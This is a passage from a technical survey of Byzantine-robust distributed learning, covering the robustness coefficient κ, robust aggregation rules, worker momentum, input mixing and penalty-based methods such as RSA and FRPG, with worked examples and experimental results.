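Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a single number for comparing such rules, the robustness coefficient κ. Let v_1, …, v_n be the vectors the server receives and A the output of the rule. For any set S of n − f workers, write v̄ for the average of their vectors. The rule has coefficient κ if, for all possible vectors and every such set S,

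‖A − v̄‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖v_i − v̄‖² over i in S)

The inequality has to hold for every set S because any of these sets could be the regular workers. The right side contains the spread of the regular workers' vectors, so the rule may make a large error only when those vectors differ a lot.

In the running example, the trimmed mean is off by 1 and the spread is 5, so the ratio is 0.2. But κ has to bound this ratio for every possible set of reports, and for five workers with one Byzantine, κ can't be below 1/3.

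The earlier example with four reports of 0 and one of 8 shows why. If the 8 is false, the regular reports have no spread, so the rule must return exactly 0. If one of the zeros is false, the rule still returns 0, but the regular average is 2 and the spread is 12, so the ratio is 4/12, or 1/3. With n − f zeros and f eights, the same calculation gives

κ ≥ f/(n − 2f)

for any rule. The table compares this limit with the coefficients that Allouah and colleagues proved for the four rules. In the costs, which leave out constants, d is the number of parameters and a is the accuracy to which the server computes the geometric median.

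| Rule | Needs f? | Cost per round | Proven κ | 1 Byzantine of 100 | 10 Byzantine of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | No | dn | 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Trimmed mean | Yes | dn log n | 6f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Geometric median | No | dn + d/a² | 4(1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| Krum | Yes | dn² | 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Limit for any rule | | | f/(n − 2f) | 0.01 | 0.125 |

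These are upper bounds, so a rule may do better than its entry, but the gap between the trimmed mean and the other three rules is real. Suppose 50 regular workers report −1, another 50 report 1, and a single Byzantine worker also reports 1. The regular workers' average is 0 and their spread is 1. Both medians and Krum return 1, because 51 of the 101 reports are 1, so their κ is at least 1 even though fewer than 1% of the workers are Byzantine. The trimmed mean drops one report from each end and averages the other 99, which gives about 0.01.

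None of the coefficients depends on the number of parameters. For the rules that treat each parameter separately, the squared error and the spread are both sums over the parameters, so a bound for one parameter also holds for the whole vector. Karimireddy and colleagues' earlier bound for the coordinate-wise median did grow with the number of parameters, but they suspected this was due to how they measured noise and not to the rule itself.

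### From the error in one round to the error floor

A bound on the error in each round leads to a bound on the final error. The argument is simplest when the workers send exact gradients. Let e be the difference between the rule's output and the true gradient ∇L_R, and let M again be the greatest curvature of any regular worker's loss.

1. With a step size of 1/M, one round lowers the average regular loss by at least (‖∇L_R‖² − ‖e‖²)/(2M).
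2. The loss can't fall below its minimum, so in a long run the average decrease per round must approach zero or become negative. The average of ‖∇L_R‖² over the rounds therefore can't stay above the average of ‖e‖².
3. By the definition of κ and (G, B)-dissimilarity, ‖e‖² is at most κ(G² + B²‖∇L_R‖²).
4. Combining the last two steps and solving for the average of ‖∇L_R‖² gives a floor of at most κG²/(1 − κB²), provided that κB² is below 1.

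In the running example, B is 0 and the trimmed mean's actual ratio is 0.2, so the formula gives 0.2 × 5 = 1. The model does settle at 4, where the average regular gradient is 1.

Ruan and colleagues proved the general version, in which the workers send noisy mini-batch gradients. Let σ² be a limit on the mean squared error of one worker's gradient estimate, and Δ the excess loss of the starting model. With step sizes proportional to 1/√T, the squared gradient of L_R, averaged over T rounds, is at most of order

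(Δ + σ²)/((1 − κB²)√T) + κ(G² + σ²)/(1 − κB²)

Only the first term shrinks with more rounds. The second term is the floor, and each quantity enters it for a different reason:

- The rule can turn a share κ of G² into error, even at the regular optimum.
- B² creates feedback, because growing disagreement increases the rule's error, which can push the model further from the optimum, where the disagreement is larger still. The division by 1 − κB² accounts for this.
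- σ² appears next to G² because the rule can't distinguish noise from real disagreement. Both spread the regular vectors apart. With plain averaging and no Byzantine workers, more rounds and smaller steps would remove the effect of the noise.

The theorem holds even if the loss isn't convex. If the squared gradient norm is also always at least 2μ times the excess loss, as it is for losses with curvature at least μ, the excess loss has a floor of order κ(G² + σ²)/(μ(1 − κB²)). The part that depends on the number of rounds, T, then shrinks as 1/T instead of 1/√T.

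If a rule reached the smallest possible κ, which is f/(n − 2f), the factor κ/(1 − κB²) would equal f/(n − (2 + B²)f), the same factor as in the lower bound for all algorithms. Robust gradient descent would then be as good as any method, up to a constant. The coefficients in the table give weaker guarantees. With 10 Byzantine workers out of 100 and B = 1, the factor is 0.14 for the smallest possible κ and 5.4 for the trimmed mean. For the other three rules, κB² is above 1 in this setting, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

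Ruan and colleagues checked the formula on a one-parameter problem with 20 regular workers and no Byzantine ones. Seven workers pulled the model one way, seven the other way, and six had losses with a different curvature. This let the researchers fix G at 1 and vary B. The server used an artificial rule whose error was always as large as κ allows. For κ equal to 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, the final error rose with B², and a larger κ increased it. The experiment confirms the formula for a rule that always has the largest allowed error, but it doesn't measure how close the median or the trimmed mean comes to that worst case.

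### How a repeated error changes the objective

Small steps average out an aggregation error that changes direction every round, but an error that keeps pointing the same way does lasting harm. With the reports 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, the trimmed mean of the gradients is x − 4 in every round, while the true average is x − 3. The server is therefore running ordinary gradient descent on a different objective, ½(x − 4)², and it reaches the minimum at x = 4 exactly. No change in the step size or the number of rounds would bring the model to 3.

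Ruan and colleagues use the same idea to prove that the floor in their theorem can't be lower in general. In a simple case, there are two regular workers with losses ½(x − 2)² and ½(x − 4)², and no Byzantine workers. The average gradient is x − 3, and G² is 1. If κ is 0.25 and the rule always returns the average minus √κ times the standard deviation of the gradients, it returns x − 3.5. The model then settles at 3.5, where the squared gradient of the true objective is 0.25, which equals κG².

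If the two losses also have different curvatures, the standard deviation depends on x. Subtracting it then both shifts and flattens the skewed objective, which moves its minimum further away. As κB² approaches 1, the full construction gives an error of at least order κG²/(1 − κB²), which matches the upper bound.

Noise can skew the objective even when the regular workers have the same loss, ½μx². Suppose each of two workers adds either σ or −σ to its gradient with equal probability. Half the time the two errors are equal, so the gradients agree and the rule returns their average. Otherwise the errors cancel in the average, but the gradients have a standard deviation of σ, so the rule subtracts √κ·σ from the average. The rule's error therefore averages −½√κ·σ even though the noise averages zero, and the model settles at √κ·σ/(2μ) instead of 0.

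These lower bounds use a rule designed to do as much damage as its κ permits. They prove that no better guarantee can follow from κ alone. A specific rule can still do much better on specific data, and a guarantee that uses more information about the rule than its κ could have a lower floor.

Attackers can produce a repeated error on purpose. Karimireddy and colleagues describe attacks that add a small bias in every round, too small to detect in any one round but large enough to ruin the model over time. In one of them, "a little is enough", each Byzantine worker sends the regular workers' average plus a small multiple of their standard deviation. The more the regular vectors vary, the further the attacker can shift its own vectors without making them stand out. The two main repairs therefore reduce the variation between the vectors that reach the aggregation rule.

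### Worker momentum

The first repair deals with noise. Instead of its latest gradient g_i, each regular worker sends a running average m_i of its recent gradients, called its momentum:

m_i ← β m_i + (1 − β) g_i

The parameter β lies between 0 and 1, and a larger β gives older gradients more weight. If the noise is independent from round to round, the average has a noise variance of about (1 − β)/(1 + β) times σ², or σ²/19 for β = 0.9. In the running example, mini-batch noise with σ² = 20 would raise G² + σ² from 5 to 25. Averaging with β = 0.9 would reduce the sum to about 6.

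The averaging has to happen before aggregation. If the server averaged the rule's outputs instead, the two-worker example would still have an error of −½√κ·σ, because averaging a bias over many rounds doesn't remove it.

Old gradients belong to old models, so the average is useful only if the model hasn't moved far in the meantime. Ruan and colleagues therefore tie the two settings together by making 1 − β proportional to the step size. Longer runs use smaller steps and longer averages, and the noise term disappears from the floor, which becomes

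κG²/(1 − κB²)

The convergence rate stays the same, but the proof requires κB² to be below 1/56 instead of below 1. This bound is probably stricter than necessary, since Ruan and colleagues note that the same proof with other constants relaxes it to 1/28 when the step size is fixed.

Momentum doesn't reduce G, because averaging a hospital's unusual gradients over time gives an equally unusual vector.

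The paper's main experiment tests both claims. Ruan and colleagues trained a small neural network on handwritten digits with 17 workers, using the four rules above with Multi-Krum in place of Krum, and compared β = 0 with β = 0.9. They separately varied the noise, with mini-batches of 1 or 64 images, and the heterogeneity, with workers' data that were either very different or similar. For the baseline, the server was given the identities of the regular workers and averaged only their messages.

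| Data | Mini-batch | Byzantine workers | Without momentum | With momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very different | 64 | 0 | Below the baseline | About the same as without |
| Similar | 1 | 0 | Far below the baseline | Close to the baseline |
| Very different | 1 | 0 or 4 | Worse than with momentum | Better, but still below the baseline |

As the theory predicts, momentum nearly closes the gap caused by noise but makes almost no difference to the gap caused by heterogeneity. In the tests with four Byzantine workers, momentum helped against all three attacks: swapped labels, gradients with the sign reversed, and "a little is enough".

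A larger network trained on CIFAR-10 images gave similar results. In this experiment, however, the researchers tried five values of β for the momentum version and reported the best final result. The version without momentum had no β to tune, so part of the momentum version's advantage could come from the extra tuning.

Much of the early work on using past gradients assumed that all regular workers had the same data. Karimireddy and colleagues combined worker momentum with bucketing to handle data that differs between workers. Allouah and colleagues proved convergence in terms of κ for B = 0, and a 2026 theorem by Ruan and colleagues allows a positive B.

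### Mixing the inputs before aggregation

The other repair deals with heterogeneity. The server replaces the received vectors with averages of several vectors, then applies one of the usual rules to these averages. The averages differ less from one another than the original vectors do because each combines data from several workers.

**Bucketing.** Karimireddy and colleagues proposed the simplest version in the paper that introduced the mimic attack:

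1. The server shuffles the n vectors at random.
2. It divides them into buckets of s vectors and averages each bucket.
3. It applies the robust rule to the n/s averages.

For buckets that contain only regular workers, this divides the expected squared difference between any two vectors by s. But a single Byzantine worker corrupts its whole bucket, so the Byzantine share can grow by a factor of up to s. To guarantee that regular buckets aren't outnumbered, s must be at most n/(2f).

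In the example with 50 reports of −1 and 51 of 1, the average of a bucket of ten is typically about 0.3 from zero, so the median of these averages is also close to zero. But bucketing raises the Byzantine share from 1 in 101 reports to 1 in 11 buckets.

Bucketing works only on average over the shuffles. With s = 2, one shuffle of the reports 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 gives the buckets (0, 6), (2, 8) and (4), whose averages are 3, 5 and 4, with median 4. Across all shuffles, the median ranges from 2 to 6 and has a mean of 4. Allouah and colleagues point out that for any shuffle there are inputs on which bucketing doesn't reduce the spread, for example when workers with identical vectors end up in the same buckets. An attacker can do the most damage in rounds where this happens.

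**Nearest-neighbour mixing.** To avoid this randomness, Allouah and colleagues let the server choose which vectors to average:

1. For each received vector, the server finds the n − f vectors closest to it, counting the vector itself.
2. It replaces the vector with the average of those n − f.
3. It applies the robust rule to the n new vectors.

Any two of these groups have at least n − 2f members in common, so most of what enters the averages is the same. A false vector can enter the average of a regular worker only by being closer to that worker's vector than some other vector that the average leaves out. This limits the damage it can do. Allouah and colleagues prove that if the original rule has coefficient κ, the combination has a coefficient of at most

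8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1)

In the example with reports of −1 and 1, each worker's neighbourhood has 100 members. A report of 1 becomes the average of 51 ones and 49 minus ones, which is 0.02, and a report of −1 becomes 0. The median falls from 1 to 0.02. The proven coefficient of the median falls from 4.1 to 0.41.

The guarantee is weaker when more workers are Byzantine. With 10 Byzantine workers out of 100, mixing raises the bound for the median from 5.1 to 5.4, so the theorem shows no improvement. With five workers in total, mixing can increase the median's error. The reports 0 and 2 become 3, the reports 6 and 8 become 5, and the report 4 becomes 3 or 5 depending on how the server breaks a tie. The median was off by 1 before mixing and is now either exactly right or off by 2.

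Experiments suggest that mixing helps far more often than the bound implies. Allouah and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 17 workers with very different data, 4 of them Byzantine. All versions used momentum with β = 0.9. The table gives each version's accuracy, averaged over five runs, under whichever of five attacks lowered it most. Plain averaging with no Byzantine workers reached 98.03%.

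| Rule | No mixing | Bucketing | Nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.19% | 36.10% | 70.07% |
| Geometric median | 57.86% | 39.83% | 75.27% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.48% | 42.80% | 75.20% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.45% | 42.80% | 79.04% |

Guessing would achieve an accuracy of about 10%. Nearest-neighbour mixing raised the worst result of every rule, including the trimmed mean, whose κ was already optimal up to a constant. Allouah and colleagues suggest that an average-case analysis might explain this improvement, since κ describes only the worst case.

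The setting was difficult for bucketing. With 4 Byzantine workers out of 17, buckets of two are the only option, and up to 4 of the 9 buckets can be spoiled. That is 44%, close to the limit of one half. The median and the trimmed mean have the same result because trimming four values from each end of nine leaves only the median.

Mixing also lowered accuracy under some attacks, which the worst-case figure doesn't show. Under "a little is enough", the geometric median reached 92.01% on its own but 81.26% with nearest-neighbour mixing. Bucketing beat nearest-neighbour mixing for the geometric median under three of the five attacks. The results also come from the inventors of the winning method, and each accuracy is the highest that a run reached during its 800 steps. An operator without trusted test data wouldn't know when to stop to get that accuracy.

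On CIFAR-10, with only 2 Byzantine workers out of 17, nearest-neighbour mixing again did much better than bucketing under the "a little is enough" attack. Bucketing with the coordinate-wise median stayed at 10% accuracy even when the workers' data were similar. Under label swapping, a much weaker attack, every version learned well. Allouah and colleagues also measured the actual ratio of error to spread during training and found that it was consistently lower and varied less with nearest-neighbour mixing.

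### Choosing a rule

If the operator has a reliable bound f and the Byzantine share is small, the trimmed mean is a sensible default. It takes little compute, and it is the only one of the four rules whose κ goes to zero as the Byzantine share does. The coordinate-wise and geometric medians suit an operator who can't estimate f, although their guarantees still depend on the true number of Byzantine workers.

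Krum is hard to recommend on its own when workers' data differ, because it returns one worker's vector, and one hospital rarely represents all the others. In the mimic-attack test by Karimireddy and colleagues, Krum reached 37.33% accuracy on differing data, compared with 78.93% for the geometric median. It reached 90.36% on identically distributed data, so it is a more reasonable choice when the server distributes the data itself.

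In the same test, centred clipping reached 91.53% without any mixing. This rule starts from a guess v of the average and adds up how far each vector lies from v, after shortening any difference longer than a radius τ:

v + (1/n) Σ (v_i − v) · min(1, τ/‖v_i − v‖), summed over all n workers

No worker can contribute more than τ/n to the change. With v = 4 and τ = 2, the reports 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 contribute clipped differences of −2, −2, 0, 2 and 2, so the output stays at 4, and it would still be 4 if the 8 were 8000. Unlike Krum, the rule uses every worker's vector, which helps when each worker holds different information. However, the operator has to choose a good guess v and a suitable radius τ.

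Worker momentum is worth adding to any of these rules when mini-batches are small. Each worker must keep one extra vector in memory between rounds, which is easy for a hospital that takes part every time but harder for a device that joins once and does not return.

Nearest-neighbour mixing makes most sense when the regular workers' data differ a lot and the number of workers is moderate. It compares every pair of vectors, so its computation grows as dn², as Krum's does. It needs 4,950 distances per round for 100 workers and about 50 million for 10,000. With that many workers, bucketing takes much less computation, and it is safest when the Byzantine share is small enough that buckets containing a Byzantine worker's vector remain a clear minority.

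## Pursuing the objective with a penalty on disagreement

Robust aggregation keeps the regular-worker objective and changes how the server combines the workers' messages. Li and colleagues instead change the objective so that ordinary gradient steps on it limit what a Byzantine worker can do. Their method, RSA (Byzantine-robust stochastic aggregation), gives each regular worker its own copy of the model and adds a penalty on the distance between that copy and the server's.

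### From one shared model to separate copies

Li and colleagues derive the penalised objective in three steps:

1. They start from the regular-worker objective plus a regulariser r(x), a term known to the server that keeps the parameters from growing too large, such as a small multiple of ‖x‖²:

   minimise Σ L_i(x) + r(x), summed over i in R

2. They give every regular worker i its own model x_i and the server a model x_0, and require all of these to be equal. This is the same problem in a different form, so it has the same solution:

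   minimise Σ L_i(x_i) + r(x_0), subject to x_i = x_0 for every i in R

3. They replace the requirement with a price:

   minimise Σ [L_i(x_i) + λ‖x_i − x_0‖₁] + r(x_0)

The ℓ1 norm ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between the two models' parameters, and the weight λ is the penalty per unit of difference.

The objective includes only regular workers, but the server can't tell which those are, so it has to treat all n workers alike. Step 2 strictly requires agreement, so a single worker that kept reporting 8000 would force the server to move to 8000. With a penalty instead, the server can leave the disagreement in place.

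### How λ caps each worker's pull

In each round, the server sends x_0 to the workers, and the workers send back their own models instead of gradients. Both sides then take a gradient step:

x_i ← x_i − γ (g_i + λ sign(x_i − x_0))

x_0 ← x_0 − γ (∇r(x_0) + λ Σ sign(x_0 − z_j)), summed over all n workers j

Here g_i is worker i's gradient estimate at its own model, and z_j is whatever worker j sends, which is x_j if worker j is regular. The sign function works on each parameter separately, returning 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one, and any value between −1 and 1 for zero.

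A Byzantine worker can send any z_j, but for each parameter the server uses only the sign of the difference between its own value and the worker's. Suppose the server's value is 4 and λ is 6. A worker that sends 8000 adds −6 to the server's sum, and so does a worker that sends 4.1. Each worker therefore contributes at most λ in absolute value to the sum for each parameter, and f Byzantine workers contribute at most fλ.

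The server doesn't need to know f to run this algorithm, and it has little extra to compute. When Li and colleagues timed 5,000 rounds, RSA and the coordinate-wise median were slightly slower than plain averaging, Krum was slower than both, and the geometric median was the slowest. However, each worker has to store its own model between rounds, just as it has to store a vector when using worker momentum.

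Li and colleagues also allow other norms in the penalty. With the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary length, λ caps the length of a worker's whole pull. With the ℓ1 norm, λ caps the pull on each parameter separately, so with d parameters the whole pull can be as long as λ√d.

### What the server really minimises

For any server model x_0, each regular worker would choose the x_i that minimises its own loss plus the penalty. Substituting these choices into the penalised objective leaves a function of x_0 alone. Dong (2026), in *Projected Penalty-Gradient Tracking for Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning*, calls this function the profiled loss. The server tries to minimise it.

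Take a worker with the loss ½(x − a)². Moving its model away from x_0 towards a costs λ per unit, and it reduces the loss by the current slope per unit. The move is worthwhile as long as the slope is steeper than λ:

- If x_0 is within λ of a, the worker stays at x_0 and contributes ½(x_0 − a)², its ordinary loss.
- If x_0 is farther away, the worker stops at a distance λ from a and contributes λ|x_0 − a| − ½λ², a straight line with slope λ or −λ.

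The server therefore minimises the regular losses with their slopes capped at λ, plus the regulariser. This is exact for any convex loss with one parameter. With more parameters, each worker contributes the gradient at its own model x_i, and Dong shows that the length of this gradient can't exceed λ when the penalty depends on Euclidean distance. A Byzantine worker that always sends z adds one more capped loss, λ|x_0 − z|.

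If λ is so large that no cap applies, the optimum for losses like these is the mean of the regular workers' values of a. If λ is very small, nearly every worker is at its cap and pushes up or down with the same force, which gives the median. Changing λ therefore moves the optimum between the median and the mean. The trimmed mean also ends up minimising an altered objective, but as a side effect of its aggregation error, whereas here the designer chooses the change by setting λ.

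### The threshold λ0 and the Byzantine error

Li and colleagues prove that the penalised optimum and the regular-worker optimum, both including r, are identical when λ is at least

λ0 = the largest norm of any regular worker's gradient at the regular-worker optimum

For the ℓ1 penalty, the norm is the largest absolute entry of the gradient, and for the ℓ2 penalty it is the gradient's Euclidean length.

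At the regular optimum, no worker can reduce its loss by more than λ0 per unit of distance by moving away, and the penalty would rise by at least that much. So every worker stays, the caps leave every slope unchanged, and the regular gradients balance as they did in the original problem. The argument relies on the penalty having a kink at zero distance. A squared-distance penalty would be almost zero for a very small move, so every worker with a non-zero gradient would drift slightly away.

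The second result concerns attacks. Suppose the regular losses and the regulariser are all strongly convex and the step sizes shrink in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of rounds. After enough rounds, the expected squared distance of the models from the penalised optimum is at most of order

1/k + λ²f²d

The error floor λ²f²d is the squared distance that a total pull of fλ per parameter can shift the server. The factor d appears because the ℓ1 penalty caps the pull on each parameter separately. With the ℓ2 penalty, the same proof gives a floor without d, because each pull has a length of at most λ. If λ is below λ0, the bound on the distance from the regular-worker optimum also includes the squared distance between the two optima.

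Mini-batch noise affects only the part of the bound that shrinks with more rounds. This is an advantage over robust aggregation without momentum, where Ruan and colleagues found that noise raises the error floor. In RSA, each worker's model accumulates many small gradient steps, so much of the noise averages out before it reaches the server.

The theorem makes no assumption about how similar the workers' data are, but λ0 depends on how much they differ. If the regular losses are 2f-redundant and there is no regulariser, all the regular gradients are zero at the optimum and λ0 is zero. A very small λ then gives the right target and leaves attackers almost no influence. If four regular workers all have a = 3 and λ is 0.1, one attacker can move the server by at most 0.025.

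When regular workers really disagree, λ0 depends on the most unusual one. One hospital with rare patients can raise the λ needed for an exact optimum. The server can't raise the cap for that hospital alone, so the cap rises by the same amount for every Byzantine worker.

### The trade-off in numbers

The optima in the running example, 0, 2, 4 and 6, lie symmetrically around 3, so the penalised optimum is 3 for every λ of at least 1. To show the effect of the cap, we change the fourth regular worker's a from 6 to 10 and use no regulariser. The regular optimum is then the new mean, 4. The four gradients there are 4, 2, 0 and −6, so λ0 is 6.

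With λ = 1 and no attack, the server settles at 3, where the capped slopes are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The workers' own models are 1, 3, 3 and 9. The worker with a = 10 has its lowest loss at a much larger value, but the cap gives it no more influence on the server than the worker with a = 4. With λ = 6, no slope at the regular optimum of 4 exceeds the cap, so the server reaches that optimum exactly.

Now we add a Byzantine worker, which can pull up or down with a force of λ:

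| λ | Server's model without an attack | Range one attacker can reach | Largest distance from 4 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 to 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 to 4.5 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 to 5.5 | 2 |
| 12 | 4 | 1 to 7 | 3 |

For λ = 6, the upper end is 5.5 because the regular workers' slopes there, 5.5, 3.5, 1.5 and −4.5, add up to 6 and balance the attacker's pull. At the lower end, the worker with a = 10 is at its cap and cancels the attacker's pull, so the lower end is the mean of the other three values, 0, 2 and 4, which is 2.

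The attacker can move the server to any point in the range by sending that number. If it sends 5 in every round with λ = 6, the regular workers' slopes at 5 add up to 4, which isn't enough to pull the server away. No regular worker is at its cap there, so their models also settle at 5. All five workers then send the same number, apart from small oscillations, so no message stands out as suspicious.

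Raising λ above λ0 only does harm. Doubling λ from 6 to 12 doubles the largest upward shift from 1.5 to 3 and so quadruples its square, consistent with the λ² in the theorem. The benefit of lowering λ below λ0 is less clear, because a smaller λ limits upward attacks but biases the server even when nobody attacks. In this example, the largest possible error stays at 2.

On the same data, the trimmed mean with f = 1 always ends between 2 and 5.33, almost the same range as RSA with λ = 6, so the penalty gives no special protection here.

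### Choosing λ and the norm

Li and colleagues recommend a λ somewhat below λ0, which gives slightly less agreement but a smaller error under attack. With λ = 4 in the example, the server settles at 3.33 without an attack, and an attacker can move it anywhere from 2 to 5. Whether that is better than λ = 6 depends on how likely an attack is and which way it would push the server.

The server can't calculate λ0 from the messages. As with G and B, a designer has to estimate it from trusted earlier runs, or try several values of λ on trusted test data. With RSA, the server can combine the messages without knowing f, but f still matters for choosing λ well, since the floor grows with f².

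Li and colleagues varied λ with 8 of 20 workers Byzantine and confirmed that both very small and very large values reduce accuracy. With a small λ, each worker relied mostly on its own data, and information spread slowly. *Stochastic Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Lin, Li and Ling, 2021) reports the same pattern on two datasets with four Byzantine workers and a different algorithm for the penalised objective.

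The right size of λ also depends on the norm. Suppose a worker's gradient at the regular optimum has 100 entries, all equal to 0.1. Keeping that worker in agreement requires a λ of 0.1 with the ℓ1 penalty, 1 with the ℓ2 penalty and 10 with the ℓ∞ penalty, which penalises only the largest difference between two models' parameters. In their comparison without attacks, Li and colleagues used λ = 0.1, 1.4 and 51 for the three norms. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 versions reached similar accuracy, while the ℓ∞ version did worse and left the workers' models furthest apart.

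### Tests of RSA on handwritten digits

Li and colleagues tested RSA on MNIST, a dataset of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. They divided the training images among 20 workers and trained softmax regression, a linear classifier, with either 4 or 8 Byzantine workers. When the images were divided at random, the results were:

- **No attack:** RSA and the geometric median came close to plain averaging and clearly beat Krum and the coordinate-wise median.
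- **Every entry of the message set to 100:** RSA and the geometric median again stayed close to attack-free training, while Krum and the coordinate-wise median got worse with 8 Byzantine workers. Plain averaging survived this attack, because adding the same number to every class's weights doesn't change which class scores highest.
- **Signs reversed and values multiplied by four:** Plain averaging failed. RSA and the geometric median did about equally well, and the coordinate-wise median slightly worse.
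- **Very large random numbers:** Plain averaging failed again. RSA and the geometric median had similar results and beat the other two rules.

On similar data, then, RSA was about as accurate as the geometric median but cheaper to compute.

The harder test gave each pair of workers the images of a single digit. Every Byzantine worker copied the messages of one regular worker, an attack that Karimireddy and colleagues later named "mimic". Four Byzantine workers removed two digits from the training data, so the best possible accuracy on a test set with all ten digits was about 0.8. Eight Byzantine workers removed four digits, which lowered the limit to about 0.6.

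With four Byzantine workers, Krum failed, and RSA beat both medians. With eight, Krum and both medians failed, while RSA still came close to 0.6. Lin and colleagues repeated the test with their own algorithm. Both medians failed again with eight Byzantine workers, because the copied worker's gradients dominated and the model learned to recognise only one digit.

The cap on the penalty's slope helps explain why RSA does well here. Each copy can pull no harder than λ, and the regular workers with other digits keep pulling too. A rule that picks a central gradient can ignore those regular workers completely, because the copies form the largest cluster.

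These results have two limitations. Li and colleagues set λ to 0.07 for most attacks, 0.01 for reversed signs with eight Byzantine workers, and 0.5 for the test with data divided by digit. The theory suggests a larger λ for more heterogeneous data, but an operator wouldn't know in advance which attack to tune for. The rival rules also lacked worker momentum and mixing, which have since greatly improved them on heterogeneous data. RSA's success in 2018 therefore doesn't show that a penalty beats robust aggregation as people would use it in 2026.

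### Smoother pulls and faster training

Lin and colleagues point out a weakness of the sign function, which is that a Byzantine worker can send an ordinary-looking model just below the server's and pull with the full force λ. Their algorithm uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a standard way to solve problems whose parts are linked by constraints. Each worker sends its pull on the server instead of its model. A regular worker's pull builds up gradually as its disagreement with the server persists, and it stays between −λ and λ. A small change in a message therefore has a small effect.

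Lin and colleagues illustrate this with one Byzantine worker and two regular workers, each with the loss ¼(x − 1)², and the regulariser ½x². The regular optimum is ½, and λ0 is ¼. With λ = ½, RSA had a larger final error than ADMM under an attack that always stayed slightly below the server's model.

The improvement doesn't extend to every attack. A Byzantine worker that sends ½ in every round moves the ADMM server to ¾, which is as far as it could move RSA. Both algorithms minimise the same objective and let a Byzantine worker exert the same steady pull on the server, and both have a theoretical error floor of order λ²f².

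Dong, Giannakis and colleagues (2020), in *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning Over Heterogeneous Datasets*, replaced the kink in the penalty with a smooth curve, known as the Huber penalty. Let y be the difference between a worker's model and the server's, and ρ a small positive number. The penalty is λ times

- ‖y‖²/(2ρ) if ‖y‖ is at most ρ
- ‖y‖ − ρ/2 if ‖y‖ is larger

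The pull grows from zero to λ as the distance grows from zero to ρ, then stays at λ. A smooth penalty allows Nesterov's acceleration, which uses earlier steps to speed up gradient descent. In theory, the error from stopping after K rounds falls as 1/K, compared with log K/√K for RSA with the step sizes Li and colleagues used in their tests. The Byzantine floor still depends on λ and f in the same way.

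In a test with 4 of 20 workers swapping labels, this method, called FRPG, reached 71% accuracy on a set of digit images after about 1,200 rounds. A version that contacts the server only every ten steps needed about 400 rounds but did ten times as much computation on each worker. RSA and the geometric median needed more than 4,000 rounds.

Once the kink is smoothed, the models no longer agree exactly, even when λ is above λ0. A worker can exert a pull only if its model differs from the server's, so the model of a worker with a non-zero gradient always differs slightly from the server's. A smaller ρ reduces the gap.

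The penalty also works without a server. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization over Static and Time-Varying Networks* (2020) applies it to workers that communicate only with their neighbours, including in networks whose connections change over time. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Stochastic Gradient Noise-Independent Learning Error* (2023) uses an objective that adds, for each pair of regular neighbours, a penalty of λ times the size of the difference between their models. Each regular worker has to protect its own model from its neighbours' messages, because any neighbour could be Byzantine.

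### Making the server enforce the cap

In RSA, the server computes the sign itself, so the cap holds whatever a worker sends. In FRPG, the workers compute their own pulls and send them. The guarantee for FRPG assumes that Byzantine workers also respect the cap, but nothing enforces this.

The problem is worse when workers compress their messages to save bandwidth. In the scheme that Dong studies, the server stores a copy of each worker's latest pull, and workers send only compressed changes to it. Limiting the size of each change wouldn't be enough, because a Byzantine worker could send a permitted change every round until its stored pull became enormous.

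In Dong's solution, the server checks the stored pull after each change and shortens it to length λ if it is longer. This projection never increases the error in a regular worker's stored pull, because the true pull is always within the limit. It also keeps a Byzantine worker's stored pull within the limit, regardless of what the worker sent.

Dong's method FRPG-CS reached 86.95% accuracy on MNIST with the projection and 2.97% without it when two Byzantine workers sent −10 times the average regular message. Removing the projection had almost no effect under an attack with much smaller messages.

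FRPG-CS divides the parameters into blocks of 50, and all workers send changes for the same 16 blocks in each round. The server picks the 13 blocks with the largest reported changes and 3 others at random. Byzantine workers can manipulate the reports, but they can't keep a block out of the random draw forever. A second method, LAG-FRPG, lets a worker skip a round when its pull has changed little.

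Dong compared these methods with ten others on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset with images of clothing. Ten regular workers held very uneven mixtures of the classes, and there were either no Byzantine workers or two. The Byzantine workers used the "Min-Max" attack, which pushes their messages as far as possible against the average regular message while keeping them no farther from any regular message than the two most distant regular messages are from each other. The table gives the mean accuracy over 20 runs for some of the methods.

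| Method | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, Min-Max | Fashion-MNIST, no attack | Fashion-MNIST, Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRPG-CS | 88.60% | 88.46% | 78.48% | 78.38% |
| LAG-FRPG | 88.72% | 87.90% | 78.57% | 77.02% |
| Projected FRPG, full messages | 88.68% | 85.97% | 78.49% | 73.99% |
| RSA with the ℓ2 penalty | 88.49% | 85.81% | 78.18% | 73.68% |
| Geometric median | 88.92% | 84.89% | 79.51% | 74.68% |
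| Trimmed mean | 89.40% | 81.10% | 76.84% | 70.30% |
| Byz-EF21-SGDM (compressed momentum) | 89.65% | 81.41% | 80.75% | 67.76% |
| Krum | 80.37% | 65.93% | 68.18% | 59.93% |

Dong's two methods had the highest accuracy under attack on both datasets. Without an attack, Byz-EF21-SGDM and the geometric median each beat them on both. The two methods save bandwidth mainly on messages to the server. With FRPG-CS, each regular worker sent 14.60 MiB, compared with 119.78 MiB for full messages, but the server's broadcasts brought the total to 134.51 MiB. The version of FRPG that contacts the server less often needed only 11.98 MiB in total. When Dong limited messages to the server to 1 MiB per worker on Fashion-MNIST, this version and several compressed rivals beat LAG-FRPG.

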